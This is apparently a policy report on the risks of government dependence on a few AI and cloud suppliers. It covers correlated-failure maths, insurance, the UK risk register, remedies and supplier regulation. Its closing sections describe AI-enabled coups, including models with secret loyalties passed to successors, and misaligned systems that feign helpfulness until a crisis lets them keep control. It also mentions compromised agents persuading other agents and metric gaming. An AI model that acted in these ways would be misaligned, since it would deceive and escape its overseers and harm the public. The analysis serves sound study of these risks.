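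The result depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for AI in government. In this example, β is almost equal to the correlation between two services' failures. The correlation of 0.48 behind the risk floor that Ross and colleagues found describes how seven language models traded shares, and there is no good reason to expect the same number for hospital software that stops working. Using it here would put the expected harm at about 0.30.

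Government records won't settle the matter soon, because ten years without a shared failure prove little about β, just as they prove little about a supplier's failure rate. Recording more services doesn't help much, since the same event would affect all of them or none. Reports of smaller incidents would help more. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government promised to look at how organisations can identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, but it has not settled the details. To be useful, a report would have to name the cause, the suppliers at each layer, and any other service that had the same problem.

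### Agents that share a model

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, have developed one of the more complete mathematical accounts of this kind of risk, for AI agents that share a foundation model. They begin with a single agent and adapt the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

The probability of a harmful action grows with the number of steps an agent takes before anyone checks its work. If each step has a chance h of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the damage multiplied by the share that nobody can undo. Reach is the number of accounts, records or systems the action can affect.

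In the main example, a customer-service agent takes 12 important steps in a session. In normal use, each step has a 0.4% chance of causing a financial loss, so the chance of at least one loss in the session is 4.7%. An attack raises these chances to 18% per step and 91% per session. It also cuts the share of the damage that staff can undo from 85% to 25%, and makes the agent's reach two and a half times as large.

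All three factors therefore get worse together, and an analyst who multiplies an average estimate of each will underestimate the expected loss. In the simulation, that shortcut gave an expected loss of $838 per session, while the true figure was $1,775. Attacks took place in only 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. It would be easy to make the same error when modelling a government if one team estimated how often a supplier fails, another how bad a failure is and a third how many services it reaches.

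#### The floor under a fleet

The second step is to put many agents on the same model. If their losses were independent, good and bad sessions would largely cancel out across the fleet, and each agent would need a smaller reserve. In the simulation, one agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover its recoverable financial losses at the 99% level. A fleet of 256 independent agents needs only $153 per agent. If the agents share a model, the reserve rises to $782 per agent, about five times as much.

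Nagaraj and Lee prove that this gap never closes, because the expected shortfall per agent cannot fall below a floor set by the shared model, however many agents join the fleet. The five-service example behaves the same way. Suppose harm simply adds up and half of all failures have a shared cause. Expected shortfall per service, over the worst 3% of years, is 0.67 for one service and 0.47 for five. With an unlimited number of services, almost exactly 1% would be down in an ordinary year, because their separate failures would average out, but all of them would be down in the 1% of years when the shared cause occurs. The average over the worst 3% of years is therefore (0.01 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.01) ÷ 0.03, or 0.34, and adding services cannot bring it any lower.

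The proof depends on the assumption that a fault in the shared model affects the whole fleet. That is reasonable for an outage or a withdrawal but less certain for mistakes, since Bommasani and colleagues found that systems built on one shared model sometimes failed the same people less often than systems trained separately. Two departments may also give the same model different instructions and data, so that a flaw which ruins one department's work never comes up in the other's.

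Assessing agents one at a time can miss the floor completely. Nagaraj and Lee set limits on the harm from a single session, then raised the correlation between attacks from 0.55 to 0.80. This broke none of the limits, because correlation changes how many sessions go wrong together, not what happens in any one of them. A department that tested only its own agent would also find nothing wrong.

#### The threshold for spreading

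Agents can also pass faults to one another. Suppose each agent that fails causes R others to fail, on average. One initial failure then leads to a total of 1 + R + R² + … failures, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − R) if R is below 1. If R is 0.5, the total is 2, and if R is 0.9, it is 10. Once R passes 1, the sum has no limit and a single fault can spread through much of the fleet.

Nagaraj and Lee include two routes of spread between agents. A fault may travel through a technical connection, for example when one agent uses another as a tool. A compromised agent may also persuade others, since agents read and act on each other's text. R is the sum of the contributions from both routes. If the technical route contributes 0.7 and persuasion 0.4, the spread would die out through either route alone, but together they come to 1.1, above the threshold of 1. Cutting the technical connections would bring R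 down to 0.4. If persuasion alone contributed more than 1, cutting every technical connection would not be enough to stop the spread.

The simple sum assumes that chains of failures rarely reach the same agents, so it describes the start of an outbreak better than the end. In a government with a few dozen closely connected agents, the chains would soon reach agents that had already failed, and the true total would be lower than the sum.

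Agents that run on different models can also share a risk. If they defer to each other more when conditions are difficult, they will start to make the same choices even though no shared component has failed. A map of suppliers would not reveal this, so the government would also need to know which agents read each other's output.

All the numbers in the model are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee did not fit it to any real deployment. They describe their paper as preliminary and call estimating the model's inputs from real use the central open problem. The proofs are good evidence that a floor and a threshold exist under the stated assumptions, but not of how high the floor is for any government or which side of the threshold its agents are on.

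### How insurers treat one provider's failure

Insurers have long had to consider shared causes, because one hurricane may bankrupt a company that can easily pay for scattered house fires. They call the build-up of exposure to a single event "accumulation risk".

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 organisations, each with a 2% chance a year of an AI failure that costs it one unit. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects 20 claims a year, and a reserve of 35 units is enough in more than 99.9% of years. Now suppose the failures all come from three AI providers, each with a third of the customers and an independent 2% chance a year of failing. The average is still 20 claims a year, but in 5.9% of years, or about one in 17, at least one provider fails, and each failure produces about 333 claims, far more than the reserve can cover.

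Three is a realistic number of suppliers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three foundation-model providers account for over 80% of deployments. They want insurers to record how much of their business depends on frontier AI, and specialists to build accumulation models for single points of failure, concentrated supply chains and failures that emerge when many agents interact.

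These problems need different data. For a single point of failure, an insurer mainly needs to know which provider each customer uses. A concentrated supply chain makes losses correlated even among customers who buy from different companies, so the insurer has to trace each product to the model and cloud it depends on, as in the map of the five services. Interaction between agents can cause losses even when every agent works as designed and every provider is up. For example, two purchasing agents could cause losses by responding to each other's prices, and a list of suppliers would not reveal that risk.

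*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* sets six conditions for a risk to be insurable, adapted from a standard list. Two of them are that losses must be independent enough for averages to be reliable and that the largest possible loss must have a limit. The possibility of a failure at a foundation-model company makes both harder to meet. The paper compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that the concentration of risk in these companies was the clearest new limit on what insurers can cover. By contrast, some insurers are already willing to cover hallucination and declining model performance. The comparison relied largely on what insurers advertise, so it may overstate what they would pay.

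Insurers have not yet priced much of the exposure. According to Trout and colleagues, most of it falls under older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Some insurers have begun to add exclusions. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude risks they cannot yet insure, such as losses from the failure of a customer's AI model provider. They also suggest that policies define which losses count as a single event, because this can determine whether a payment limit applies once or a thousand times.

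The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and would benefit from a larger market for such insurance. But the advice to leave out provider failures goes against that interest, so it is a fairly good sign that insurers cannot price them. Insurers can leave these failures out, but a government that carries its own losses and relies on one provider bears the risk whether or not anyone has estimated it.

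Insurers also doubt that past claims are much use here. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an agent can finish by itself doubles about every four months, and recommend testing systems directly instead of waiting for loss records. β is hard to estimate from past records for the same reason, since ten years of outage records would mostly cover the time before agents did much of departments' work.

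### Scoring risks one at a time

Most governments don't build a joint model of this kind, but many keep a register of national risks. The UK government published its current one, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July as the public version of a classified assessment. It has 95 entries, 87 standalone and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

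Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after assessors exclude very unlikely extremes. This avoids comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, according to an internal guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Under the method for the 2023 edition, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each risk has one owner, a department or other government body, which also assesses it.

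The scenario then gets two scores from 1 to 5. The impact score reflects its most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The likelihood score covers the next five years, or two years for attacks, because those threats change faster. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2–1%, 3 means 1–5%, 4 means 5–25% and 5 means more than 25%.

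This method is good at comparing a flood with a power cut, but it can miss the risk from a shared supplier. A service that fails in 2% of years has a 9.6% chance of failing at least once in five years, so it scores 4 for likelihood. All five services in the example would score 4, whether their failures were independent or had one cause. The difference appears only if somebody adds a sixth entry for the loss of all five, and that entry's score depends on the same unknown fraction as before.

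| Fraction of failures with a shared cause | All five fail together within five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost never | 1 |
| 10% | just under 1% | 2 |
| 50% | 4.9% | 3 |
| 100% | 9.6% | 4 |

The 2026 register does include entries of this sixth kind. It has a new one for "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, and two more for the disruption of data infrastructure, by accident and by cyber attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* also lists a new scenario for an attack on police systems. The UK government gives the digital resilience failure a 4 for both likelihood and impact. A likelihood of 4 means a 5–25% chance in five years, or between 1% and 5.6% a year. That range includes the 2% in the five-service example, but its top is more than five times its bottom.

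A single entry also covers only one version of the event. A department could use it to prepare for a bad outage, but not to work out how much the risk would rise if another ten services moved to the same supplier. The government would need to recalculate the scenario with different maps to find that out, and it can't do that with a pair of scores.

Critics have complained that the register pays too little attention to connections between risks. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* criticised an earlier edition for using the word "cascading" only twice. The 2026 guide does more, describing how a national power cut could disrupt water, communications and transport, and telling organisations to check whether their plans would work if several emergencies happened at once. The government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services.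 That is a sensible way to deal with scenarios nobody predicted, but it works less well if several departments' emergency plans depend on the same supplier.

A separate document, the Chronic Risks Analysis, covers slow-moving risks, including AI and reliance on global supply chains. Departments must explain how these risks worsen the sudden emergencies in the register. The analysis would therefore cover growing dependence on one AI supplier, while the register would cover that supplier's sudden failure. The classified assessment may connect the two more closely than the public documents do.

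## Ways to reduce the shared risk and what each costs

In the five-service example, the expected harm is 0.30 if half of all failures have a shared cause and harm grows with the square of the number of services that fail. Expected harm would fall to about 0.15 if the government halved each service's failure rate, reduced the fraction of failures with a shared cause from 50% to 10%, or halved the harm that every failure does. A government could therefore compare the costs of these remedies for the same reduction in harm, but it would need better estimates of these numbers than any government has now.

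No single remedy works against every danger.

| Remedy | Mainly reduces | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Separate systems and data | The reach of a break-in, and what a supplier can infer | Flaws in the product, withdrawal |
| A second supplier kept ready | Harm from outages and withdrawal | Mistakes both products make |
| Portable data and open standards | The time and cost of leaving | Sudden outages |
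| Rehearsed fallbacks | Harm from any stoppage | Stolen data, errors nobody notices |
| Staged updates | The reach of a faulty update | Fires, break-ins, legal orders |
| Limits on one supplier's share | The number of services one failure stops | Suppliers shared at a lower layer |
| Building in house | Lock-in and withdrawal | The department's own faults |

### Separating customers' systems and data

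A supplier can give each department its own copy of the software, its own encryption keys and its own support staff. An intruder who gets into one copy then doesn't automatically reach the others. Nobody at the supplier sees enough records to combine them either, so in the coin example nobody would see both results.

Separate copies of a system still share a risk if they use the same keys, as the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's customers showed. A support engineer with accounts on five customers' systems creates a similar risk.

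The extra staff are expensive. Keeping one specialist on duty day and night takes about five full-time employees, so five separate teams need 25 people where one shared team might manage with five. Separation also gives up some of the benefit of joining records, which is often why a government bought the platform. Separate copies offer no protection against a defective update, because they all run the same code.

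### A second supplier kept ready

Suppose all five services use one supplier that fails in 2% of years, and the government is considering a standby supplier. If the beta factor (β) between the two suppliers is 10%, both are down in only 0.23% of years. Each department's own expected loss falls by about 0.018, so the five departments together would pay at most 0.09 for the standby. But the government's expected harm falls by 0.44, because harm grows with the square of the number of services that fail. If the decision were left to the departments, they would turn down a standby that cost 0.2, even though it is worth more than twice that to the government. This is a good reason to pay for standbys from a central budget.

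There is little public evidence on what a standby would cost. UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that the government told MPs its financial systems cannot produce annual figures for departments' spending on digital transformation. Competing bids would give some idea of the price, but large contracts don't always attract them. AWS was the only bidder for a ten-year, £472m contract with the tax authority in March 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* (2026).

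A second supplier on standby makes the service more reliable, but it also gives attackers another way to reach the department's data. If attackers break into each supplier in 1% of years, and the break-ins are independent, a department that keeps its data with both suffers a theft in about 2% of years. The department could store only an encrypted copy with the standby and keep the key itself, but the standby would then take longer to start. Staff also have to learn two products, and a second AI model is likely to repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

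### When everyone diversifies in the same way

Diversification can make each member of a group safer while making the group as a whole less safe, as Beale and colleagues found in their models of banks. If all the banks hold the same mix of assets, a loss large enough to ruin one will ruin them all.

Sharing several suppliers can make each service more reliable but also make it more likely that all the services fail at once. Suppose five services each use a different supplier, and each supplier fails independently in 2% of years. If all five services instead spread their work across the same five suppliers, so that each service can survive the loss of one supplier but not two, each fails in only 0.38% of years. But the services now always fail together, so the chance of losing all five in a year rises from about 3 in a billion to 0.38%.

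Whether the government is worse off depends on how fast harm grows with the number of failures. If harm grows with the square of that number, the expected harm falls slightly, from 0.108 to 0.096. If it grows with the cube, the expected harm rises from 0.12 to 0.48.

In Beale and colleagues' models, the expected cost of several banks failing together depended largely on how much risk the banks took and how much their holdings differed. They suggested that regulators could encourage banks to diversify differently from one another. For public services, that would mean choosing different pairs of suppliers.

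Suppose each service has a main supplier and a backup, and all suppliers fail independently in 2% of years. Each service then fails in 0.04% of years, whichever pair it uses. If all five services use the same pair, the expected harm is 25 × 0.0004 = 0.01. If there are five suppliers and each service uses a different pair of them, the expected harm is about 0.002. The expected harm to the government falls by almost four fifths, although no department is safer. When a main supplier fails, its backup has to take on only one extra service instead of five.

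The government would have to manage five suppliers instead of two, and no department would have a reason to ask for this, since its own risk would stay the same. The comparison with banks is also limited, because a bank can divide its money in any proportions, while a tax department can't easily run a fifth of its main system on each of five clouds.

### Portable data and open standards

A department can leave a supplier more quickly if it can export its records in a format that other products read. When one team had two years' notice to move five services, one after another, and each move took 18 months, the services went without a product for a total of 156 months. If open standards had halved the time each move took, the total would have been 36 months. The saving is so large because each move delays all the later ones.

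Replacing an AI model takes more than portable records. *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends putting a software layer between a department's applications and the model, so that staff can change the model without rewriting everything that uses it. It also advises against relying on features that only one provider offers. The department then gives up some useful features, and the layer is another component that can fail. Portable records also don't shorten security approvals, which may have been the slowest part of replacing Claude at the Pentagon.

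Suppliers can make leaving expensive even when the data are portable. McCluggage complains of "egress fees", which customers pay to move data out of a cloud, and of licence terms and bundles that make competing products less attractive.

Open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse, reduces dependence on a single company. But two competing products may contain the same open-source component, and a flaw in it would affect both. The House of Lords Library quotes Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, as saying that 96% of commercial software depends on open-source technology to some degree.

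### Manual and simpler fallbacks

A fallback is a simpler way to do the work when the usual tool stops, such as a telephone line, a spreadsheet or a fixed set of rules. It can help whether the stoppage comes from an outage, a dispute or a court order. South Korea's disease control agency got by with a hotline and web forms for about a month.

*The AI Resilience Gap* argues that a fallback that exists only on paper is "not a control". Staff have to be available, know how to do the work without AI, and practise it. If a bank replaces the fixed rules that monitor its payments with an AI model and switches the old rules off, those rules are no longer a working fallback, even if the bank's records still list them as one.

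A bank that adds a chatbot but keeps its staffed call centre is better protected, because customers can still reach staff if the chatbot fails. If the chatbot works well, managers may be tempted to cut the call centre, and the fallback would gradually disappear. To keep a similar fallback, a public service that bought AI to save on staff would have to keep paying some of the staff it had hoped to cut.

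Having staff practise working without the tool takes fewer resources. If 100 caseworkers each do this for four days a year, at half their normal speed, the department loses the equivalent of 200 working days, or just under 1% of the team's annual working time.

An AI model can keep answering as its answers get worse, so a department may not notice that it needs to switch to a fallback. *The AI Resilience Gap* suggests testing a model regularly on cases with known answers and deciding in advance how many errors are too many. A department can do this with any model, but finding the cause of the errors is harder when the supplier runs the model and can change it without notice.

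### Staged updates

CrowdStrike's defective file crashed about 8.5 million machines because the company sent it to everyone at once. If the company had sent it to 1% of those machines first and engineers had then stopped the rollout, about 85,000 would have crashed. Emergency call centres would have had a good chance of avoiding the crash, particularly if their main and backup machines had been in different stages of the rollout. CrowdStrike said after the outage that it would stagger such updates in future.

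Delaying security updates is risky because they often protect against attacks that have already begun, and customers in the last stage of a rollout stay exposed longest. A supplier could delay urgent protections by hours and new features by weeks.

Staging updates works best for faults that appear immediately. If an updated AI model mishandles one case in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 cases has only about a 10% chance of including one, and somebody would still have to notice the mistake. Departments that use AI for decisions about people therefore need longer trials than those only checking that their computers will start.

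### Limits on one supplier's share

A government could cap the share of its services that depend on any one supplier. In this table, each supplier fails independently in 2% of years, and harm grows with the square of the number of services that fail.

| Suppliers for five services | Largest share | Expected harm | All five fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 2% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.26 | 0.04% |
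| 3 | 40% | 0.19 | 0.0008% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.11 | 0.0000003% |

Adding a second supplier achieves 60% of the reduction in risk that five would, so a moderate cap may be better value than a strict one. A strict cap can be a mistake if the smaller suppliers are less reliable. Five suppliers that each fail in 4% of years produce an expected harm of 0.23, which is only slightly less than the harm from two that each fail in 2% of years, and the average number of failures doubles.

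The cap should count services, weighted by importance, rather than money spent. It must also apply at every layer, since services with different contractors may all depend on the same sign-in system.

### Building in house

A department that owns its software doesn't risk a supplier raising the price or leaving. In *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*, Onwurah (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee that examined digital government, recommends building software in house or buying it from British companies.

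A Palantir executive made the opposite case to the US House Armed Services Committee in 2024, arguing that building software from scratch can delay important technology by years and wastes money on products that can't match commercial ones. He blamed the practice partly on officials' fear of lock-in. Palantir has an obvious interest in this argument, but the British record gives it some support. Onwurah's own committee lists several digital projects that overspent or delivered too little, including the NHS's national IT programme and the identity service GOV.UK Verify. Contractors worked on these projects too, so the problems are better evidence that large public projects are difficult than that civil servants build bad software.

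A government's own system can also be a single point of failure. The South Korean government ran the Daejeon data centre itself, and one fire there still stopped hundreds of services. In-house software may depend on a rented cloud or model. A department that installs a downloadable model on its own machines can keep using it whatever the developer does, but must maintain and secure the system itself.

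### The committee's report on digital government

*Rewiring the state*, published by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 June 2026, named Palantir, Microsoft and AWS among the few large companies on which the public sector depends. The MPs found the government "worryingly comfortable" with this dependence. They also found that ministers could not make informed decisions because data on digital spending, which exceeds £26bn a year, was inadequate.

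Palantir concerned them most, and they called its growing presence an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to UK Parliament's *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026). Their main recommendations, as Computer Weekly lists them, were that the government should:

- use the 2027 break clause to end Palantir's NHS contract, replace the platform with an in-house or British one, and publish a costed exit plan by the end of 2026
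- write a strategy to end lock-in, with targets for using a wider range of suppliers
- publish details of cloud contracts, including break clauses and licence terms
- require public bodies to prefer open-source software
- reserve a minimum share of technology budgets for British start-ups and smaller companies
- explain how it would protect citizens' data if American authorities demanded it under the CLOUD Act

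Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026) reported that the MPs also said it would be "irresponsible" to introduce a national digital identity before dealing with this dependence. Their warning fits the evidence on shared risk, because many services would come to rely on the identity system.

Some objections to Palantir have little to do with shared risk. According to the House of Lords Library, the committee objected to the company's work for American immigration services and to its co-founder's criticism of the idea of a national health service. These objections would apply even if Palantir had only one small contract. A British company that took over the whole NHS platform would be less exposed to American orders, but an outage would affect just as many hospitals.

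British replacements are also more realistic for data platforms than for the most capable AI models. The House of Lords Library notes that 44 of the 50 companies on Forbes magazine's 2026 list of promising private AI firms are American, and only one is British.

#### The objection about Microsoft

McCluggage supports ending Palantir's NHS contract but argues that the dependence on Microsoft is much deeper. The committee named Microsoft, but he thinks it gave the company too little attention. He also worries that civil servants who have only used Microsoft's products find it hard to imagine an alternative.

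He is probably right about outages and lock-in, since far more public bodies use Microsoft's products than Palantir's. Palantir may be the greater concern for sensitive inferences from combined records, because its products are designed to join datasets. Publishing cloud contracts would help with both companies, but would not reveal an AI assistant included in an office software licence.

#### The government's response

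The committee published the government's response on 22 October 2026. Ministers agreed to write a strategy against lock-in, based on more internal expertise and wider use of open standards. They also promised a plan by the end of the year for a taskforce to replace outdated systems. They neither promised to use the break clause in Palantir's contract nor ruled it out, and in November they continued the contract until 2029.

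McCluggage had predicted that at most a handful of the recommendations would soon become policy. He told Computer Weekly that committees "shine a light; they don't drive change". Their reports don't bind the government, and its response so far consists mostly of plans.

It is also less clear who would carry out the strategy. In July the government announced that it would abolish the department responsible for digital government and split its duties among three others, according to UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). Remedies such as having departments use different pairs of suppliers need someone with authority over every department, because no department gains by adopting them alone.

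Before the department was abolished, one of its ministers, Kanishka Narayan, described the problem as reliance on "narrow supply chains or single points of failure" rather than on any one country. He favoured diversification and investment in British AI. Diversification works well against outages, but not against US government orders if all the alternatives are American.

### How financial regulators supervise shared suppliers

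Banks also share technology suppliers, and financial regulators have begun to supervise some of these suppliers directly. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* that the first four, AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, came under the regime on 13 July 2026. The Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and three others in November, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

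The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority supervise these companies jointly. Their rules require a designated supplier to test whether its important services would survive severe but plausible disruption, rehearse its response to incidents, and report serious ones. The regulators can demand information, investigate, give directions and, as a last resort, restrict the supplier's services to financial firms. That last power would be hard to use, because suddenly cutting thousands of firms off from their cloud services would cause the disruption the regulators want to prevent.

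Banks still have to manage their own suppliers and plan for failures, as International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* explains. They must identify their important services, decide how much disruption each can tolerate, and show that they can stay within those limits.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, also covers both financial firms and their technology providers. Financial firms must test their systems and report major incidents, and the largest must let specialists simulate an attack at least every three years. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors published their first list of critical technology providers, which names 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, Bloomberg and SAP.

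EU supervisors can inspect these suppliers. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, they can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. They can also make recommendations. These don't bind the supplier, but national regulators can, as a last resort, order a financial firm to stop using it.

#### AI companies

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the EU's first list or among Britain's first four. Britain added five companies in November, but only two appear in Wraight's headline, so it's unclear from the headline whether the five include a specialist AI developer. Both regimes do cover Google, which develops its own models, and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's.

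That coverage may not extend to the way AI models go wrong. *The AI Resilience Gap* warns that rules about how long a service may be unavailable will not cover a model that keeps responding but becomes less accurate. It proposes that banks also limit how inaccurate a service may become.

There is a good argument for supervising AI developers as well as their customers. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that a bank may not know about a risk in a model it uses because the developer keeps the information confidential, the developer is also unaware of the risk, or the risk arises only when several companies' products work together. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but give suppliers duties according to what each knows and controls. Microsoft funded the research. The proposal would give companies like Microsoft more duties but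 leave most of the responsibility with their customers.

Supervision can make a shared supplier fail less often or recover faster, but it doesn't reduce the number of customers who depend on it. Britain's supervisory regime is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents failures.

### Suppliers to government departments

There appears to be no comparable regime for companies that government departments depend on. The Treasury's test concerns financial stability, so Palantir's work for the NHS and the Ministry of Defence wouldn't count. Departments may still benefit when regulators make AWS or Microsoft improve a data centre that serves both government and banks. The government's list of strategic suppliers helps officials manage its dealings with each company, but it doesn't give a regulator power to test or inspect those companies.

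As introduced in 2025, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services such as hospitals and energy companies, but it would not put central government departments under the same duties. In June 2026 some MPs proposed an amendment that would make the government publish a strategy assessing the risks of overseas technology in critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs call for UK government to back sovereign IT* (2026). The amendment would not require the government to limit its dependence on that technology.

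For now, departments mostly judge suppliers one contract at a time. In November 2026 the MP Clive Lewis asked the Foreign Office what it had concluded from decisions in France, Switzerland and the German army to leave or exclude Palantir. The minister Chris Elmore replied in a written parliamentary answer that his department had no contracts with Palantir, so it had not assessed how to leave one. He added that it considers national security grounds for excluding a supplier case by case, under the Procurement Act 2023. That check isn't designed to measure how much of the government already depends on a supplier.

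## Concentrated AI capability and power over government

A department can depend on a supplier without taking orders from it. Arguments about AI in government often confuse three things that can occur separately. Concentrated risk means that many services can fail together. Concentrated capability means that only a few companies or states can build the best systems. Concentrated power means that only a few people can decide what those systems do.

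Software can concentrate risk without concentrating capability or power. Log4j is a free component, maintained by volunteers, that other programs use to record what they do. After a serious flaw in it became public in December 2021, organisations worldwide had to search their systems for it at the same time. But many teams could have written a similar component, and the volunteers had no say in what anyone used theirs for.

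A company that is still testing the world's best model in its own laboratory has capability, but no service depends on the model yet, and a government may still be able to block its release. Even a released model gives its developer limited power. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports that at the G7 summit in France in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met heads of government under a protocol normally used for states, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei was central to the discussions. But in the same month, Anthropic switched off its two best models for every customer because of an American export order.

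Power can also be concentrated when capability and the risk of a shared failure are not. Suppose five departments run five different systems, all ordinary and easy to replace, but one minister's office writes the instructions for all of them. No single fault would stop all five, and building them takes no rare skills, but a few people would decide how every system treats the public.

Remedies for one kind of concentration can therefore leave the others in place. In that government, a second supplier would reduce the damage from an outage, but the minister's office would write the second supplier's instructions too.

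### How capability could lead to dependence

In theory, governments come to depend on the most capable AI model in three steps: many departments adopt it, they find the substitutes worse, and their staff forget how to do the work without it. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

The best evidence that capability attracts government users is the National Security Agency's use of Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. Ordinary offices seem to choose for other reasons. Australian agencies mostly got Copilot through licences they already had, so their use of it is little evidence that it was the best assistant available. Claude was for a time the only model in the Pentagon's classified cloud, partly because Anthropic had been the first company to get a model approved. A department can come to depend on a product that is merely adequate because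 it is convenient or already approved.

How much worse a substitute would be depends on the task and on who measures it. The Free Press Journal article cites an estimate by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the leading American models by about eight months. DeepSeek, using its own tests, estimates about two months. If the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every four months, as Trout and colleagues report, a model eight months behind can finish tasks only a quarter as long, and one two months behind, about 70% as long. That difference would matter a great deal to a team looking for weaknesses in a network but hardly at all to an office drafting letters. A department that loses one leading American model can often switch to another, which may be no worse.

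There is little direct evidence that government staff have lost skills because of AI. The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel after losing Claude still knew how to search datasets by hand. The better evidence is Toh and Mullins's account of how the US government increasingly outsourced its technology from the late 1970s, and in the process lost much of its own ability to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected competition to make technology cheaper and better, but the defence industry merged into a handful of dominant companies and costs did not fall.

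That history took decades and mostly concerned weapons, so it's only a rough guide to how fast staff in a benefits office might lose the ability to assess claims. It does suggest that a government can lose skills without anyone choosing that outcome. A government that waits to act until its staff can no longer do the work will also find it hard to hire people who can judge whether the supplier does it well.

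### The argument about AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group seize control of a country. Anyone who tries this today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers to obey orders and civil servants to keep the ministries running. Any of them may refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist. If AI systems can do their work, whoever controls the systems no longer needs them.

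They describe three ways this could happen.

- **Open loyalty:** A head of government or a general replaces staff with AI systems that obey him personally.
- **Secret loyalty:** Someone at a developer trains a model to serve a particular person while it appears to serve its users. If the model then helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access:** A few people keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, to break into computers or to design weapons.

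An illegal order is harder to carry out when it needs the cooperation of many people who decide independently. Suppose, for illustration, that an order needs 100 officials, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. All 100 would comply only 0.6% of the time. If copies of one model held all 100 posts and always made the same choice, with a 5% chance of refusing, they would all comply 95% of the time.

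Real officials influence one another, and plotters can often bypass the five who refuse on average. A shared model can also protect against a coup. If developers had trained it to refuse such orders 95% of the time, the whole government would usually refuse. This is why Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to help with coups, and want outsiders to check models for secret loyalties. They also recommend that several groups, including different branches of government, have access to the most capable systems.

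There is some evidence that refusal by staff matters. Toh and Mullins recount that Google withdrew from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets with AI, after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. But Palantir quickly took over the contract, so the protest only changed which company did the work.

Past cases involving shared suppliers support one part of the coup argument, that control at a single point can reach many departments. Within days of President Trump's order about Anthropic, most of the affected civilian agencies were dropping the company's tools. In 2023 a single stolen key could open almost any mailbox in Microsoft's cloud. Neither case shows whether AI could do the work of an army, or whether a secret loyalty would survive testing. Taking a tool away from officials is also far easier than making them obey an illegal order.

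Buying AI systems from several companies would help protect government against secret loyalties, since a plotter inside one developer would reach only some departments. It would do little against a president who commands every department's systems, whichever company made them. Protecting against that would require systems that follow the law even when the president tells them not to, and someone other than the president who can check that they do.

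The plotters would also put themselves at risk by replacing the soldiers with AI systems, because few people would be left to stop them if the systems turned out to have other aims.

### One misaligned model in many posts

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers and users don't intend. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) did much to shape the argument that such systems could gradually take control from people without any person planning it.

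Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes two scenarios. In one, AI gets very good at whatever people can measure. A police force that wants less crime might get a system that is excellent at reducing reported crime, which it can do partly by discouraging people from reporting crimes. As more of society runs on such measures, people find it harder to see and correct what is going wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

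In the other scenario, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system has reason to behave helpfully while people can still replace it, so developers rate it highly and keep it. Later, in a war or another crisis, many automated systems fail together and people cannot recover. Good behaviour then no longer helps the systems keep their influence, so they act to keep control. One objection is that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a breakdown, so they might restrain one another.

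Christiano's account doesn't require a single model, since systems from different companies could also go wrong together if their developers trained them in similar ways. Capable models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes this more plausible. The extreme case is one model in many posts, where β, the share of failures with a common cause, could be close to 1.

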